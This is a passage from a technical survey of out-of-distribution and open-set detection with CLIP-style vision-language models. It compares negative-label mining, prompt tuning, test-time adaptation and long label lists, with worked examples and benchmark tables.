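With a bank of only 100 words, NegLabel's rule of picking the words most distant from the known labels is nearly useless, and random words do much better. The most distant words in WordNet, like "theorem" in the example above, fit neither known nor unknown images. Increasing the bank from 10,000 to 50,000 words brings in words close to the known labels, and the harm from false negatives starts to outweigh the benefit of extra coverage.

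### Why more words help, up to a point

Jiang and colleagues give a simplified model of this. Suppose a known image matches each negative label with probability p₁, and an unknown image matches each with a higher probability p₂. The matches are independent, and the rule rejects an image that matches too many of the M negative labels. The number of matches then has a mean of Mp and a variance of Mp(1 − p). For large M it is close to a normal distribution, which gives

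FPR95 ≈ Φ( [1.645 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) − √M (p₂ − p₁)] / √(p₂(1 − p₂)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Take p₁ = 2% and p₂ = 4%. With 250 negative labels, a known image matches 5 on average and an unknown image 10. The two distributions overlap a lot, and FPR95 is about 33%. With 1,000 labels the averages are 20 and 40, and FPR95 falls to about 2%. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to M, while the spread around them grows only with its square root.

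The formula predicts that FPR95 will go to zero as the user adds words, but the measurements above show that it does not. Jiang and colleagues point to two assumptions that fail in a large bank. New words repeat what old ones cover, so an image that matches "coyote" is also likely to match "jackal", and the second match adds little information. New words are also closer to the known labels, which shrinks the difference between p₂ and p₁. If a word fits known images better than unknown ones, adding it makes rejection worse.

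### Random strings and random vectors

Miller and colleagues tried meaningless negative labels. They generated random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and passed them through the text encoder. They also drew random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the vectors of the known labels. They rejected an image whenever its best match was a negative label, without computing a score. They used their two-pass test on ImageNet.

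| Model and negatives | Open-set errors | Correct answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageBind, none | 50,000 | 38,405 | 76.8% |
| ImageBind, 500 random words | 29,172 | 35,859 | 71.7% |
| ImageBind, 2,500 random words | 22,872 | 34,179 | 68.4% |
| ImageBind, 2,500 random vectors | 33,349 | 35,954 | 71.9% |
| CLIP, none | 50,000 | 31,023 | 62.1% |
| CLIP, 2,500 random words | 35,092 | 28,657 | 57.3% |
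| CLIP, 2,500 random vectors | 40,497 | 29,291 | 58.6% |

With 2,500 random words added as labels, ImageBind made less than half as many open-set errors, but its accuracy fell by 8.4 points because a nonsense word scored higher than the correct label on 4,226 images. Nonsense words can work because every string gets a vector. No known label fits an unknown image well, so with thousands of extra vectors there is a fair chance that one fits slightly better than the known labels.

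Whether adding the negative words is worthwhile depends on how common unknown images are. In this test, the 2,500 words removed 54% of the open-set errors but turned correct answers into rejections for 8.5% of all known images. If fewer than about 13% of the images a user receives are unknown, adding the words removes more correct answers than errors. That estimate leaves out the benefit of rejecting known images that the model would have mislabeled.

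For some models, the reduction also overstates the benefit. Miller and colleagues found that for CLIP and ALIGN the random words mainly removed low-confidence errors, which a threshold on the softmax share would have caught. CLIP's precision at 95% recall rose only from 46.2% to 49.8%, and its recall at 95% precision fell from 3.4% to 1.6%. With ImageBind, the random words also removed confident errors, and precision at 95% recall rose from 52.8% to 66.1%.

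Random vectors were less predictable than random words. For CoCa, 2,500 of them removed only 134 errors out of 50,000. For SigLIP, they removed more than 95% of the errors, but accuracy fell from 75.7% to 21.1%. Random strings pass through the text encoder and end up where the model puts text, whereas random vectors are drawn without regard to how each model arranges text and images. Individual negatives also varied a lot. The string "awy" caught far more errors for ImageBind than most others, and Miller and colleagues suggest studying what makes such vectors effective.

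Other detectors and methods learn negative vectors from images or update them during use, and the next section deals with those.

### Neutral sentences and suggestions from a language model

A negative label can also be a sentence that would suit almost any photo. *Concept Matching with Agent for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adds neutral prompts such as "a large photo of the scene we live in", which it calls agents, although they are fixed text. A dog photo should match "dog" much better than a neutral prompt, while a photo of something unlisted should match the neutral prompt about as well as any label.

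Their score, called CMA, is MCM with the neutral prompts added to the denominator. Only known labels can appear in the numerator. The temperature is 1, and there are as many neutral prompts as known labels. Suppose three neutral prompts each have a similarity of 0.20 to the dog photo and 0.24 to the wolf photo. The dog's score is 1.350 / (3.768 + 3.664) = 0.182, and the wolf's is 1.284 / (3.691 + 3.814) = 0.171. The dog's score is 6% higher than the wolf's, compared with 3% higher under MCM.

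Part of the effect comes from prompt length. Lee and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 pictures with meaningless placeholder text and found that longer text got higher similarities. They suggest this is because CLIP was trained mostly on long sentences. They therefore use class names without a template for the known labels, which gives the longer neutral sentences an advantage on images that match none of the names. Templates are usually recommended for accuracy, but Lee and colleagues report that CMA does not harm classification on ImageNet.

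On the ImageNet test, CMA had an FPR95 of 32.79%, compared with 42.82% for MCM in the same experiment. NegLabel's published 25.40% is lower, but CMA needs only 1,000 extra sentences for ImageNet and no word bank. CMA did better than NegLabel on Places, with 29.86% against 35.59%, perhaps because a sentence about a scene suits photos of places particularly well.

Average FPR95 differed by almost 20 points between the best and worst neutral prompts. The sentence about "the scene we live in" was far from the best on average, but it gave its best results when the unknown images were scenes from the SUN dataset. Lee and colleagues see this as a chance to tailor prompts to a situation. However, anyone who picks the prompt after seeing results on the unknown images will overestimate performance. The researchers generated their prompts with a language model and then chose among them by hand, and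 they acknowledge that finding good neutral prompts without training is an open problem. They also note that neutral prompts do little against unknown images that closely resemble a known class.

EOE, a 2024 method, instead prompts a language model for the names of classes that look similar to the known ones. Given "dog", the model might generate "wolf", "coyote" and "fox". NegLabel's distance rule tends to leave out such similar classes. The user still has to make sure that none of the generated names describes a known class, and the names may not include the unknown class that turns up.

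*Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, by Mengyuan Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), extends NegLabel by adding phrases made of an adjective and a broad category, such as "small machine". One such phrase can fit many different unknown images, whereas a narrow term such as "theodolite" fits almost none.

### Correcting for false negatives with statistics

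NegLabel assumes that a word far from the known labels is a true negative. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* that cosine similarity doesn't guarantee this. They estimate how much the false negatives contribute and subtract it, rather than trying to remove every false negative from the bank.

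The derivation starts from a word list that nobody has sorted. Some share ρ of its words describe known classes, like "puppy", and the rest are true negatives. If Q is the distribution of words in the list, P⁺ the distribution of words that describe known classes and P⁻ the distribution of true negatives, then

Q = ρ P⁺ + (1 − ρ) P⁻.

Nobody can sample from P⁻ directly, but the equation can be rearranged:

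P⁻ = (Q − ρ P⁺) / (1 − ρ).

The ideal score uses only true negatives. As the number of negative labels grows, it approaches

score = N / (N + λ E⁻),

where N is again the sum over the known labels, E⁻ is the average of exp(s / τ) over true negatives, and λ is a weight that stands for the number of negative labels. Because averages follow the same arithmetic as the distributions,

E⁻ = (E_Q − ρ E⁺) / (1 − ρ).

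Here E_Q is the average over the unsorted word list, which is easy to compute, and E⁺ is the average over words that describe known classes. Putting this into the ideal score and multiplying top and bottom by (1 − ρ) / λ gives

score = aN / (aN + E_Q − ρ E⁺), with a = (1 − ρ) / λ.

Peng and colleagues also prove that the error from estimating the two averages with finite samples shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of each sample size.

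For the average E_Q, they choose 12,000 WordNet words that lie in dense regions of the embedding space, meaning that their 100 nearest neighbours are close by. Unlike NegLabel's rule, this does not compare the words with the known labels. For the average E⁺, they add a small amount of random noise to the known labels' text vectors, assuming that a nearby vector has a similar meaning. They set ρ to 0.5, split the words into 100 groups and average the group scores, as NegLabel does.

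| Test with ImageNet as the known classes | NegLabel, FPR95 | Debiased mining, FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.91% | 1.78% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 20.53% | 16.90% |
| Scenes (Places) | 35.59% | 32.13% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 38.67% |
| Average | 25.40% | 22.37% |

AUROC rose from 94.21% to 94.52%. The method also beat NegLabel with three other CLIP image encoders, lowering FPR95 by 1.7 to 3.0 points. It slightly outperformed NegPrompt, which learns its negative prompts in training and had an FPR95 of 23.01%. Peng and colleagues mention conjugated semantic pools but leave them out of the comparison, so it does not show that debiased mining is the best method of this kind.

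It is also doubtful that the subtraction is what produces the gain. The noise that Peng and colleagues add to the known labels is tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per entry, so the noisy vectors are almost copies of the originals. If they were exact copies, E⁺ would equal N / K for K known labels. Dividing top and bottom of the score by N then gives

score = a / (a − ρ / K + E_Q / N).

As long as the denominator stays positive, this score depends on the image only through E_Q / N, as does NegLabel's score for the same group of words. The two scores would therefore rank images in the same order within each group, and their rankings could differ only after averaging across groups.

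The running example shows the same thing. With coyote, forest and puppy as the words, a similarity of 0.24 between "puppy" and the wolf, ρ = 0.5 and λ = 3, the correction lowers the dog's score from 0.27 to 0.18 and the wolf's from 0.05 to 0.02. The dog still ranks above the wolf, but the correction does not undo the harm from adding "puppy", because the noisy copies of "dog" measure only how well the photo fits "dog" and give no specific information about "puppy".

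Much of the improvement may therefore come from the new way of choosing words. Peng and colleagues report that results are stable across a wide range of values for ρ, which is consistent with this. Running their word selection with NegLabel's ordinary score would test it directly.

### Does the word bank overlap with the test?

NegLabel's most striking result is on the plant photos from iNaturalist, where it accepted 1.9% of unknown images and MCM accepted 32.2%. WordNet contains many plant names, so its bank of negative labels may cover the benchmark's unknown classes. If it does, the result is weaker evidence that NegLabel can reject unknown images in general.

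Peng and colleagues ran NegLabel with two other word lists. One is a sample of 70,000 words from a collection tagged by part of speech, and the other is a list of about 20,000 common English words. They ran the experiment to show that their own method works with different lists, but the results also give a rough idea of how much NegLabel depends on its word list. The table gives FPR95, with MCM for comparison.

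| Negative labels | Plants (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (MCM) | 32.20% | 38.80% | 46.20% | 58.50% | 43.93% |
| WordNet | 1.91% | 20.53% | 35.59% | 43.56% | 25.40% |
| Part-of-speech list | 3.25% | 25.93% | 43.09% | 50.11% | 30.59% |
| Common words | 65.43% | 24.22% | 34.83% | 67.75% | 48.06% |

With negative labels drawn from common words, NegLabel accepted twice as many plant photos as MCM, which uses no negative labels. Its results on scenes barely changed. Common English has many words for places, such as "kitchen" and "beach", but far fewer for plant species or kinds of surface. The list is also much smaller than WordNet, so the bank has to include words closer to the known labels, but that would hurt every column. Since the scene results barely changed, the missing vocabulary more likely explains the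 results on plants and textures.

Varying the number of words supports the same conclusion. With just the 200 WordNet words most distant from ImageNet's labels, NegLabel accepted 2.59% of the plant photos but 50.87% of the SUN scenes. So these words are already very good at catching plants, probably because many of them are botanical or otherwise fit plants.

NegLabel benefits from having words related in meaning to the test classes in most of its 100 groups, and WordNet provides such words for plants. It doesn't depend on having the exact class names, because the grouping prevents any one name from moving the score by more than 0.01. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results from the previous section, the method with negative labels also beat MCM, by 18.5 points of FPR95. NegLabel beat MCM by the same margin on the older test, where error rates were much lower.

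A fixed bank therefore works better when its labels cover the kinds of unknown images the user will meet. WordNet may be of little help for a factory camera that sees unlisted machine parts, because general dictionaries have few words for them. The user can add catalogue terms after checking that none describes a listed part.

To measure the effect, a tester could remove every word in the bank that names an unknown test class or lies close to one in WordNet, then rerun the test. If FPR95 on plants rose from 2% to 30%, the original figure would be a good estimate only for users whose unknown images the bank covers well. Checking which negative labels score highest on the rejected images takes less work. If photos of unlisted plants match plant words, the bank covers them. If they match unrelated words, rejection works by chance, as it does with random strings, and may not work on other unknown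 images.

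## Training or adapting the model to reject

A bank of negative labels works only if some of its words fit the unknown image. Other methods train the model to reject, or adjust it using the images it receives. These methods need more data or computation, and some make the model worse at handling new labels.

### Why "a photo of no dog" fails

A model can avoid a word bank by pairing each label with its negation. It would reject a photo that fits "a photo of no dog" better than "a photo of a dog". Suppose a dog photo has similarities of 0.30 to the positive sentence and 0.28 to the negative one, and a wolf photo has 0.25 and 0.24. The positive sentence scores higher for both photos, so the rule accepts the wolf as a dog. The negative sentence even fits the dog photo better than the wolf photo, because it contains the word "dog".

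These numbers are invented, but CLIP does behave this way, and its training data may explain why. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched the 414 million captions of LAION-400M for negation terms and found them in 2.9 million, or 0.70%. Many of those negations are unrelated to the picture, as in "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings". Captions usually describe what a photo shows, so the text encoder had few examples from which to learn the difference between "dog" and "no dog".

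Park and colleagues then gave a large CLIP model photos of faces, each with two opposite sentences, for example one that described the person as wearing glasses and one that denied it. Averaged over 40 attributes, CLIP chose the right sentence 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CLIP also had to recognise each attribute, so some of its errors may not come from negation.

Retraining the text encoder on 229,000 image-text pairs, with captions that a language model had rewritten to include accurate negations, helped a small CLIP model choose between a caption that mentions an object and one that denies it. Its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 80.2%. On a harder test, matching a negated description to one of two similar objects, it rose only from 57.7% to 64.1%. Even a model that understood negation perfectly would have to combine the negations of all the labels to reject an image,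 because "no dog" is also true of a cat photo.

### CLIPN's separate encoder for "no"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and added a copy of the text encoder, which they trained on negated sentences such as "a photo without a dog". The training data were CC-3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images. For each image and caption, they computed

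no-share = exp(s_no / τ) / [exp(s_yes / τ) + exp(s_no / τ)],

where s_yes is the image's similarity to the caption and s_no its similarity to the negated caption. One loss pushes the no-share towards 0 for an image's own caption and towards 1 for the other captions in the batch. A second loss pushes each caption's vector away from the vector of its negation. Like CLIP's own training, the first loss assumes, sometimes wrongly, that no other caption in the batch fits the image.

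In use, the method computes the ordinary softmax shares p_j and reduces each one by its no-share. Whatever is left over goes to an extra "unknown" class:

unknown = 1 − [p_1 (1 − no_1) + … + p_K (1 − no_K)].

The rule rejects the image if this value exceeds every known label's share. At a temperature of 0.07, the wolf photo's shares for dog, cat and car are 55%, 27% and 18%. If the no-shares are 80%, 95% and 95%, the unknown class gets 87% and the rule rejects the photo. The dog photo has shares of 70%, 17% and 13%. If its no-share for "dog" is 10%, the unknown class gets 35% and the rule accepts the photo.

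CLIPN lowered FPR95 on the ImageNet test from MCM's 42.7% to 31.1%. Part of the gain may come from a different CLIP model, because Wang and colleagues copied MCM's figure from the 2022 paper but built CLIPN on a model trained on LAION-2B. A simpler rule, which checks only the top label's no-share, reached 38.6% but had a lower AUROC than MCM. NegLabel, from Jiang and colleagues, later did better with mined words and no training, so CLIPN is now mainly of historical interest.

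### Learning prompts from a few photos

Few-shot methods use a handful of labelled photos of each known class. Most of them build on CoOp, which learns the wording around the class name in four steps:

1. Replace the words "a photo of a" with 16 vectors that training can change. The class name follows them as before, and all classes share the same vectors.
2. Take between 1 and 16 photos of each known class and compute their softmax shares over all the known labels.
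3. Compute the loss, −log(share of the correct label), which is close to zero when the correct label gets nearly everything.
4. Change the 16 vectors slightly to reduce the loss, and repeat for 50 passes through the photos. Both encoders stay unchanged.

CoOp was designed for accuracy on known classes. If most dog photos show grass, the loss also rewards a "dog" vector that matches grass, so a photo of an empty lawn may score too high for "dog". *LoCoOp* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) trains on the background as a stand-in for unknown images.

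LoCoOp compares each of a photo's 14 by 14 regions with all the labels. If the photo's correct label isn't among the region's K best matches, the region counts as background. Miyai and colleagues set K to 200 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The loss for a background region is

loss = −log(share of the correct label for the whole photo) + 0.25 × (−H),

where H is the entropy of the region's label shares. Raising H stops the background from favouring any label. A patch of lawn with shares of 70%, 20% and 10% for dog, cat and car has an entropy of 0.80, and training pushes it towards the maximum of 1.10.

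K has to suit the number of labels, since a rule based on the top 200 labels would find no background on a list of three. But K doesn't need precise tuning, since LoCoOp still clearly beat CoOp at K = 980, when only about one region per photo counted as background.

The table gives FPR95 on the ImageNet test with two rejection scores, along with accuracy on the known classes.

| Training | Photos per class | FPR95 with MCM | FPR95 with GL-MCM | Accuracy |
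| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 42.8% | 35.5% | 67.0% |
| CoOp | 1 | 44.8% | 36.6% | 66.2% |
| LoCoOp | 1 | 40.2% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| CoOp | 16 | 36.8% | 30.7% | 72.1% |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 34.0% | 28.7% | 71.7% |

With one photo per class, CoOp was slightly worse at both rejection and classification than CLIP without prompt tuning. With 16 photos per class and MCM scoring, LoCoOp lowered FPR95 by 8.8 points from the same baseline. Ordinary prompt tuning accounted for 6.0 of those points and the background loss for the other 2.8. LoCoOp is slightly less accurate than CoOp, and Miyai and colleagues suggest this may be because backgrounds can help classification, as when grass is a clue that a photo shows a dog.

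More training data did not necessarily help. CLIP models fine-tuned on the full ImageNet training set, with about 1,000 photos per class, reached about 79% accuracy, but the methods that used them had an FPR95 between 37% and 50%. NegLabel's FPR95 of 25.4% is also lower than LoCoOp's best of 28.2%, which required eight labelled photos per class.

### Learning negative prompts

LoCoOp changes how the known labels are worded but adds nothing for an unknown image to match. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced NegPrompt, which learns negative wordings as well. It first runs CoOp on 16 photos per class and freezes the result. It then learns two negative prompts, each a series of vectors followed by a class name, using three losses:

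- The first spreads each training photo's softmax shares evenly over all the negative prompts, so that none of them fits a known image especially well.
- A second loss keeps each negative prompt close to the ordinary prompt for the same class. Without it, the negatives could drift to where they match nothing, like the word "theorem" in the earlier example.
- The third pushes the negative prompts of one class apart, so that they cover different unknown images.

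Li and colleagues say the first loss moves the negatives away from known images. The loss only pushes the shares to be equal, which could also happen if every negative fitted a photo equally well. However, their measurements support the intended result, because known images were on average closer to the ordinary prompts and unknown images closer to the negative ones.

The score is MCM with the negative prompts added to the denominator. Suppose the closest negative prompt has a similarity of 0.26 to the dog photo and 0.27 to the wolf photo, and the other negative prompts are too dissimilar to matter. At a temperature of 0.01, the dog photo scores 0.98 and the wolf photo 0.12.

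NegPrompt's FPR95 on the ImageNet test was 23.0%, compared with 28.7% for LoCoOp and 42.7% for MCM. Li and colleagues copied several of the comparison figures from other papers, so small differences mean little. They give CoOp's average FPR95 as 51.7%, but the four results behind it average 38.9%, so the improvement over CoOp is about 16 points, not the 28 they report. Training the ordinary and negative prompts together, instead of in two stages, raised FPR95 to about 90%.

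A second test, similar to the wolf problem, treated half of ImageNet's hunting dog classes as known and other four-legged animals as unknown.

| Method | FPR95 |
| --- | --- |
| LoCoOp | 61.1% |
| MCM | 56.4% |
| CoOp | 50.8% |
| CLIPN | 10.6% |
| MaxLogit (highest score before softmax) | 8.7% |
| NegPrompt | 7.6% |

LoCoOp did worse than no training, perhaps because it trains on image backgrounds in place of unknown classes, and the grass behind a dog is a poor substitute for a fox. NegPrompt did best, but MaxLogit, which resembles raw cosine, came within about a point of it. Raw cosine also beat MCM on the list of bird species in the earlier section. For a narrow list, a raw score is therefore worth trying before training anything.

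*Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes LSN, which learns separate negative prompts for each class, whereas NegPrompt learns one set of vectors that works with any class name.

*Unknown Text Learning for CLIP-Based Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns a small set of basis vectors and adds them in different proportions to build "unknown words", which serve as negatives that are not tied to class names. The only training images are photos of known classes, so the method sets a small constant as the target for how well the unknown words should fit them. For a dog photo, the target might be 95% for "dog" and 5% for the unknown words. A target of zero would probably push the unknown words so far away that they stopped competing for any image. The method also learns a separate context for the known classes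 to prevent the two kinds of training from interfering. Ma and colleagues report better results than comparable methods on several benchmarks.

### Updating the negatives in use

A deployed system constantly receives unlabelled images, some of which show the unknown classes it has to reject. Test-time adaptation uses these images to improve the rejection rule without changing the encoders.

AdaNeg, a 2024 method by Zhang and Zhang, keeps NegLabel's word bank unchanged and also stores the vectors of incoming images that it confidently classifies as known or unknown. It builds negative vectors from the stored unknown images and combines the resulting score with NegLabel's. If many photos of unlisted mushrooms arrive, later mushroom photos will closely match the stored ones, even if no word in the bank describes them.

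Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*, update the words too. Their method, CoEvo, handles each image as follows:

1. Compute a text score with NegLabel's formula and an image score with the same formula, using stored image vectors instead of words. The preliminary score is 80% text and 20% image, since few images are stored at first.
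2. Choose a threshold that splits recent scores into two groups, each as compact as possible.
3. If the image scores clearly above the threshold, treat it as known. Store its vector under the best-matching known label, and add to the bank the five words least similar to the image.
4. If it scores clearly below, treat it as unknown. Store its vector with the negatives and add the five words most similar to it.
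5. Recompute the scores and decide, now with 20% text and 80% image. Images near the threshold also get a decision, but they change nothing in memory.

The table compares the methods on the older ImageNet test and on OpenOOD's near and far unknowns. The middle three columns give FPR95.

| Method | Older test | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Images per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 69.5% | 23.7% | 962 |
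| AdaNeg | 18.9% | 67.5% | 17.3% | 504 |
| CoEvo | 10.2% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 408 |

On the older test, updating only the words lowered FPR95 from 25.0% to 21.8%, updating only the stored images lowered it to 17.4%, and updating both lowered it to 10.2%. This test suits adaptation because each run mixes ImageNet with a single dataset of unknowns, such as plants or scenes, so early unknown images resemble later ones. A system that receives a different kind of unknown each time would gain less.

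Adaptation barely helps with near unknowns, and CoEvo still accepts nearly two in three of them. In the comparison by Tang and colleagues, LAPT, a prompt-tuning method, had the lowest error on near unknowns, at 58.9%.

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that the text vector for a class name differs systematically from the vector that would best represent the class's images, and that better negatives alone cannot fix this. Its method also updates class vectors using unlabelled incoming images.

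### How mistakes reinforce themselves

The system adapts without correct labels. If it accepts a wolf as a dog and stores the wolf's vector under "dog", the next wolf will match "dog" more closely.

CoEvo keeps up to ten vectors for each label and gives more weight to those closest to the new image. Suppose a new wolf photo has a similarity of 0.25 to the text vector for "dog" and 0.60 to each of nine stored dog photos. The weighted average is about 0.59. If a wolf photo with a similarity of 0.80 replaces one of the dog photos, the average rises to about 0.65. At a temperature of 0.01, that rise makes the "dog" term in the image score more than 200 times larger.

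False rejections can spread in the same way. After rejecting a wolf, CoEvo adds the five words most similar to the photo, which might include "husky". Its update rule skips words already in the bank but doesn't check whether a new word describes a known class. If it adds "husky", the system may start rejecting photos of huskies and storing them as unknown.

The main protection is the margin around the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin setting of 0.5, only images scoring above 0.75 or below 0.25 change the memory. Tang and colleagues found that wider margins improved results up to a point. When a label's memory is full, a new image replaces the least certain stored image only if the new one is more certain. The text vectors of the known labels never change, which gives the system a fixed reference.

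These protections stop doubtful images from entering the memory, but confident mistakes can still get in. The wolf photo had a share of 99.3% for "dog" at CLIP's own temperature, and such an image could enter the memory and stay there. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their update rule may work poorly with very noisy or adversarial inputs.

### When almost all or almost no images are unknown

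Tang and colleagues varied the proportion of known images (ImageNet) to unknown ones (SUN scenes).

| Known to unknown | 1:100 | 1:10 | 1:1 | 10:1 | 100:1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NegLabel | 23.0% | 20.5% | 21.6% | 25.9% | 19.7% |
| AdaNeg | 28.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 17.4% |
| CoEvo | 17.0% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 14.8% |

These figures are labelled FPR95, but they seem to measure something else. With 100 known images, every result is a whole percentage, and with 1,000, every result is a multiple of 0.1%. The table therefore probably shows the share of known images rejected when the threshold rejects 95% of unknown ones. Lower is still better. NegLabel does not adapt, so its variation between 19.7% and 25.9% roughly indicates the sampling noise.

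Both adaptive methods did best with balanced inputs and lost much of their advantage at the extremes. At a known-to-unknown ratio of 1:100, AdaNeg rejected five more known images than NegLabel, a difference within the noise. The 100 known images could cover at most 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so most labels had no photo. At 100:1, the methods had only 100 unknown images to learn from.

The threshold always divides the recent scores into two groups, so the system can reject known images even when it receives no unknown ones. Suppose all the images are known and score between 0.6 and 1.0, and the threshold settles at 0.8. With a margin setting of 0.1, CoEvo treats every image scoring below 0.72 as unknown and stores it as a negative. These are likely to be dim photos and unusual members of known classes, and storing them makes the system less likely to accept similar images later. With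 a margin setting of 0.5, the limit is 0.40, and none of these images is stored as a negative.

### Does tuning make the model less open-vocabulary?

After prompt tuning, the user can still type any class name because the text encoder has not changed. But the learned vectors that precede every name were optimized for the training classes.

Li and colleagues tested the effect by training on photos of only the first 100 ImageNet classes and then using all 1,000 labels. The table gives FPR95, with CoOp's average recalculated from its four results.

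| Method | Photos of all 1,000 classes | Photos of 100 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoOp | 38.9% | 45.3% |
| LoCoOp | 28.7% | 37.1% |
| NegPrompt | 23.0% | 25.9% |

MCM had 42.7% without training, so CoOp trained on a tenth of the classes was worse than no tuning. LoCoOp's 28.7% was obtained with the GL-MCM score, which gives 35.5% without training. If Li and colleagues used the same score for the 100-class run, LoCoOp's tuning also made results slightly worse. NegPrompt worsened by only about three points, probably because its negative vectors work with any class name.

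Training on only some of the known classes hurt rejection more when the unknown classes resembled the known ones. In the hunting dog test, training on a tenth of the known classes raised CoOp's FPR95 from 50.8% to 74.6% and NegPrompt's from 7.6% to 19.9%. Untuned MCM's FPR95 was 56.4%.

Accuracy on new labels held up better. NegPrompt trained on 100 classes reached 71.9% accuracy over all 1,000, compared with 72.1% when trained on all of them and 67.0% for MCM. Since 900 of the classes had no training photos, tuning does not appear to have reduced accuracy on new labels of the same kind. However, all the photos came from ImageNet, so the result is little evidence of how a model tuned on animals would handle labels for satellite images.

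Changing the text encoder itself is riskier because it can lower the model's ordinary classification accuracy. In Park and colleagues' comparison, CLIP-bnl, an earlier attempt to teach CLIP negation, scored 53.3% on ImageNet, while the original small CLIP scored 62.0%. Their own retrained version of the small CLIP scored 61.0%, and their larger models lost almost no accuracy or improved slightly. CLIPN avoids the problem by leaving the original encoders unchanged, and it can produce a "no" sentence for any new label.

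With test-time adaptation, the memory can make the system reject a newly added class. If the user adds "wolf" to the class list, the memory may already contain the word "wolf" and many wolf photos as negatives, and the system would then reject wolves. The user has to clear the memory, or at least remove entries that fit the new label, every time the list changes.

### When training is worth it

A user who mainly needs to reject far unknowns should start with mined negative labels. NegLabel needs no photos and still beats LoCoOp on the usual test. NegPrompt scores 2.4 points higher than NegLabel but needs 16 photos per class.

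Few-shot tuning makes more sense when the label list is stable, the photos already exist and accuracy on the known classes also needs to improve. Sixteen photos per class raised ImageNet accuracy by about five points, while a word bank does not improve accuracy on known classes. Tuning may also help with near unknowns, although results in the hunting dog test depended heavily on the method. It is less suitable for a name the model never learned, such as "Velmo", because CoOp and its successors change only the words around the name. Adjusting the name's own vector with a few photos, as Chen and colleagues did, deals with that problem directly.

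If labels change often, the user can check whether tuning hurts performance on new labels before choosing a method. They tune the model on half of the current labels, then compare its accuracy and FPR95 on the other half with those of the untuned model. If the tuned model does worse, it will probably also do worse on labels added later.

Adaptation in use suits a system that regularly receives both known and unknown images, where the same kinds of unknown image recur. It is a poor choice if unknown images are very rare or if people can submit images to mislead the system. A simple check is to run the unadapted rule on the same images, since a growing number of disagreements between the two may be the first sign that the memory has filled with mistakes.

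## Whether a list of every noun removes the unknown class

The rejection methods described so far all assume that the label list is incomplete. A user could instead try to complete it by adding every noun in the dictionary, so that every photo would show a listed class and rejection would be unnecessary. Miller and colleagues grant that, in theory, the open-set problem disappears once the list contains every possible label.

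Listing every noun is also fairly practical, because the text encoder has to process each word only once, and NegLabel already compares every image with 10,000 extra words in about a millisecond. A useful list may even be much shorter than a dictionary, since a few thousand names may cover most of what people would mention in ordinary photos. In *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations* (Pont-Tuset, Gygli and Ferrari, 2019), 124 annotators labeled 15,000 images using any words they liked, and their 729,000 labels contained 4,020 classes.

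Even with a complete list, the model still has to pick the right word from thousands of candidates, and researchers have mostly tested this part of the argument.

### Accuracy and rejection on longer lists

Miller and colleagues started with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and added more and more names from WordNet. They added only the most specific terms in the hierarchy, and only cousins of ImageNet classes, which share a grandparent with an ImageNet class but not a parent. Over ten random selections of names, both accuracy and rejection got worse as the list grew. They conclude that listing every noun may not be a feasible way to avoid the problem of unknown classes.

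The added names belong to related but distinct classes, so choosing one of them is usually a real mistake. A full dictionary also contains synonyms and broader terms, which would cause further problems. The fall in accuracy is direct evidence against the argument, because the right name was on the list and the model chose another. The rejection result is weaker evidence, because the second pass of the test always removes the image's own class, however long the list is. It shows that unknown classes are harder to reject with a long but incomplete list than with a short one.

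Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, measured how much accuracy can fall as class names are added. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. A small CLIP model labelled 81.2% of the insect pictures correctly when it had only the five insect names, and 57.0% when the other 95 names were added. Averaged over the stages of adding names, the loss was 21 points for medium-sized mammals and half a point for flowers. On ImageNet photos, with different groups, CLIP models lost 2 to 3 points on average.

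Ren and colleagues also searched WordNet for the three nouns that would most reduce CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Adding "bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae" lowered accuracy by 52.7 points. They suggest that CLIP represents abstract words poorly, but some of these answers are not really wrong. Equidae is the horse family, so the word is true of every horse picture, although horses make up only a tenth of the images and can account for at most ten points of the drop. "Bitmap" arguably describes any small digital picture. A dictionary contains many words like these, and nobody would think to remove them in advance.

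### Why a longer list produces more errors

The invented example below adds five words to the list of dog, cat and car. The table leaves out "cat" and "car", which fit neither photo well.

| Photo | dog | wolf | coyote | husky | puppy | canine | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 | puppy |
| Wolf | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 | canine |

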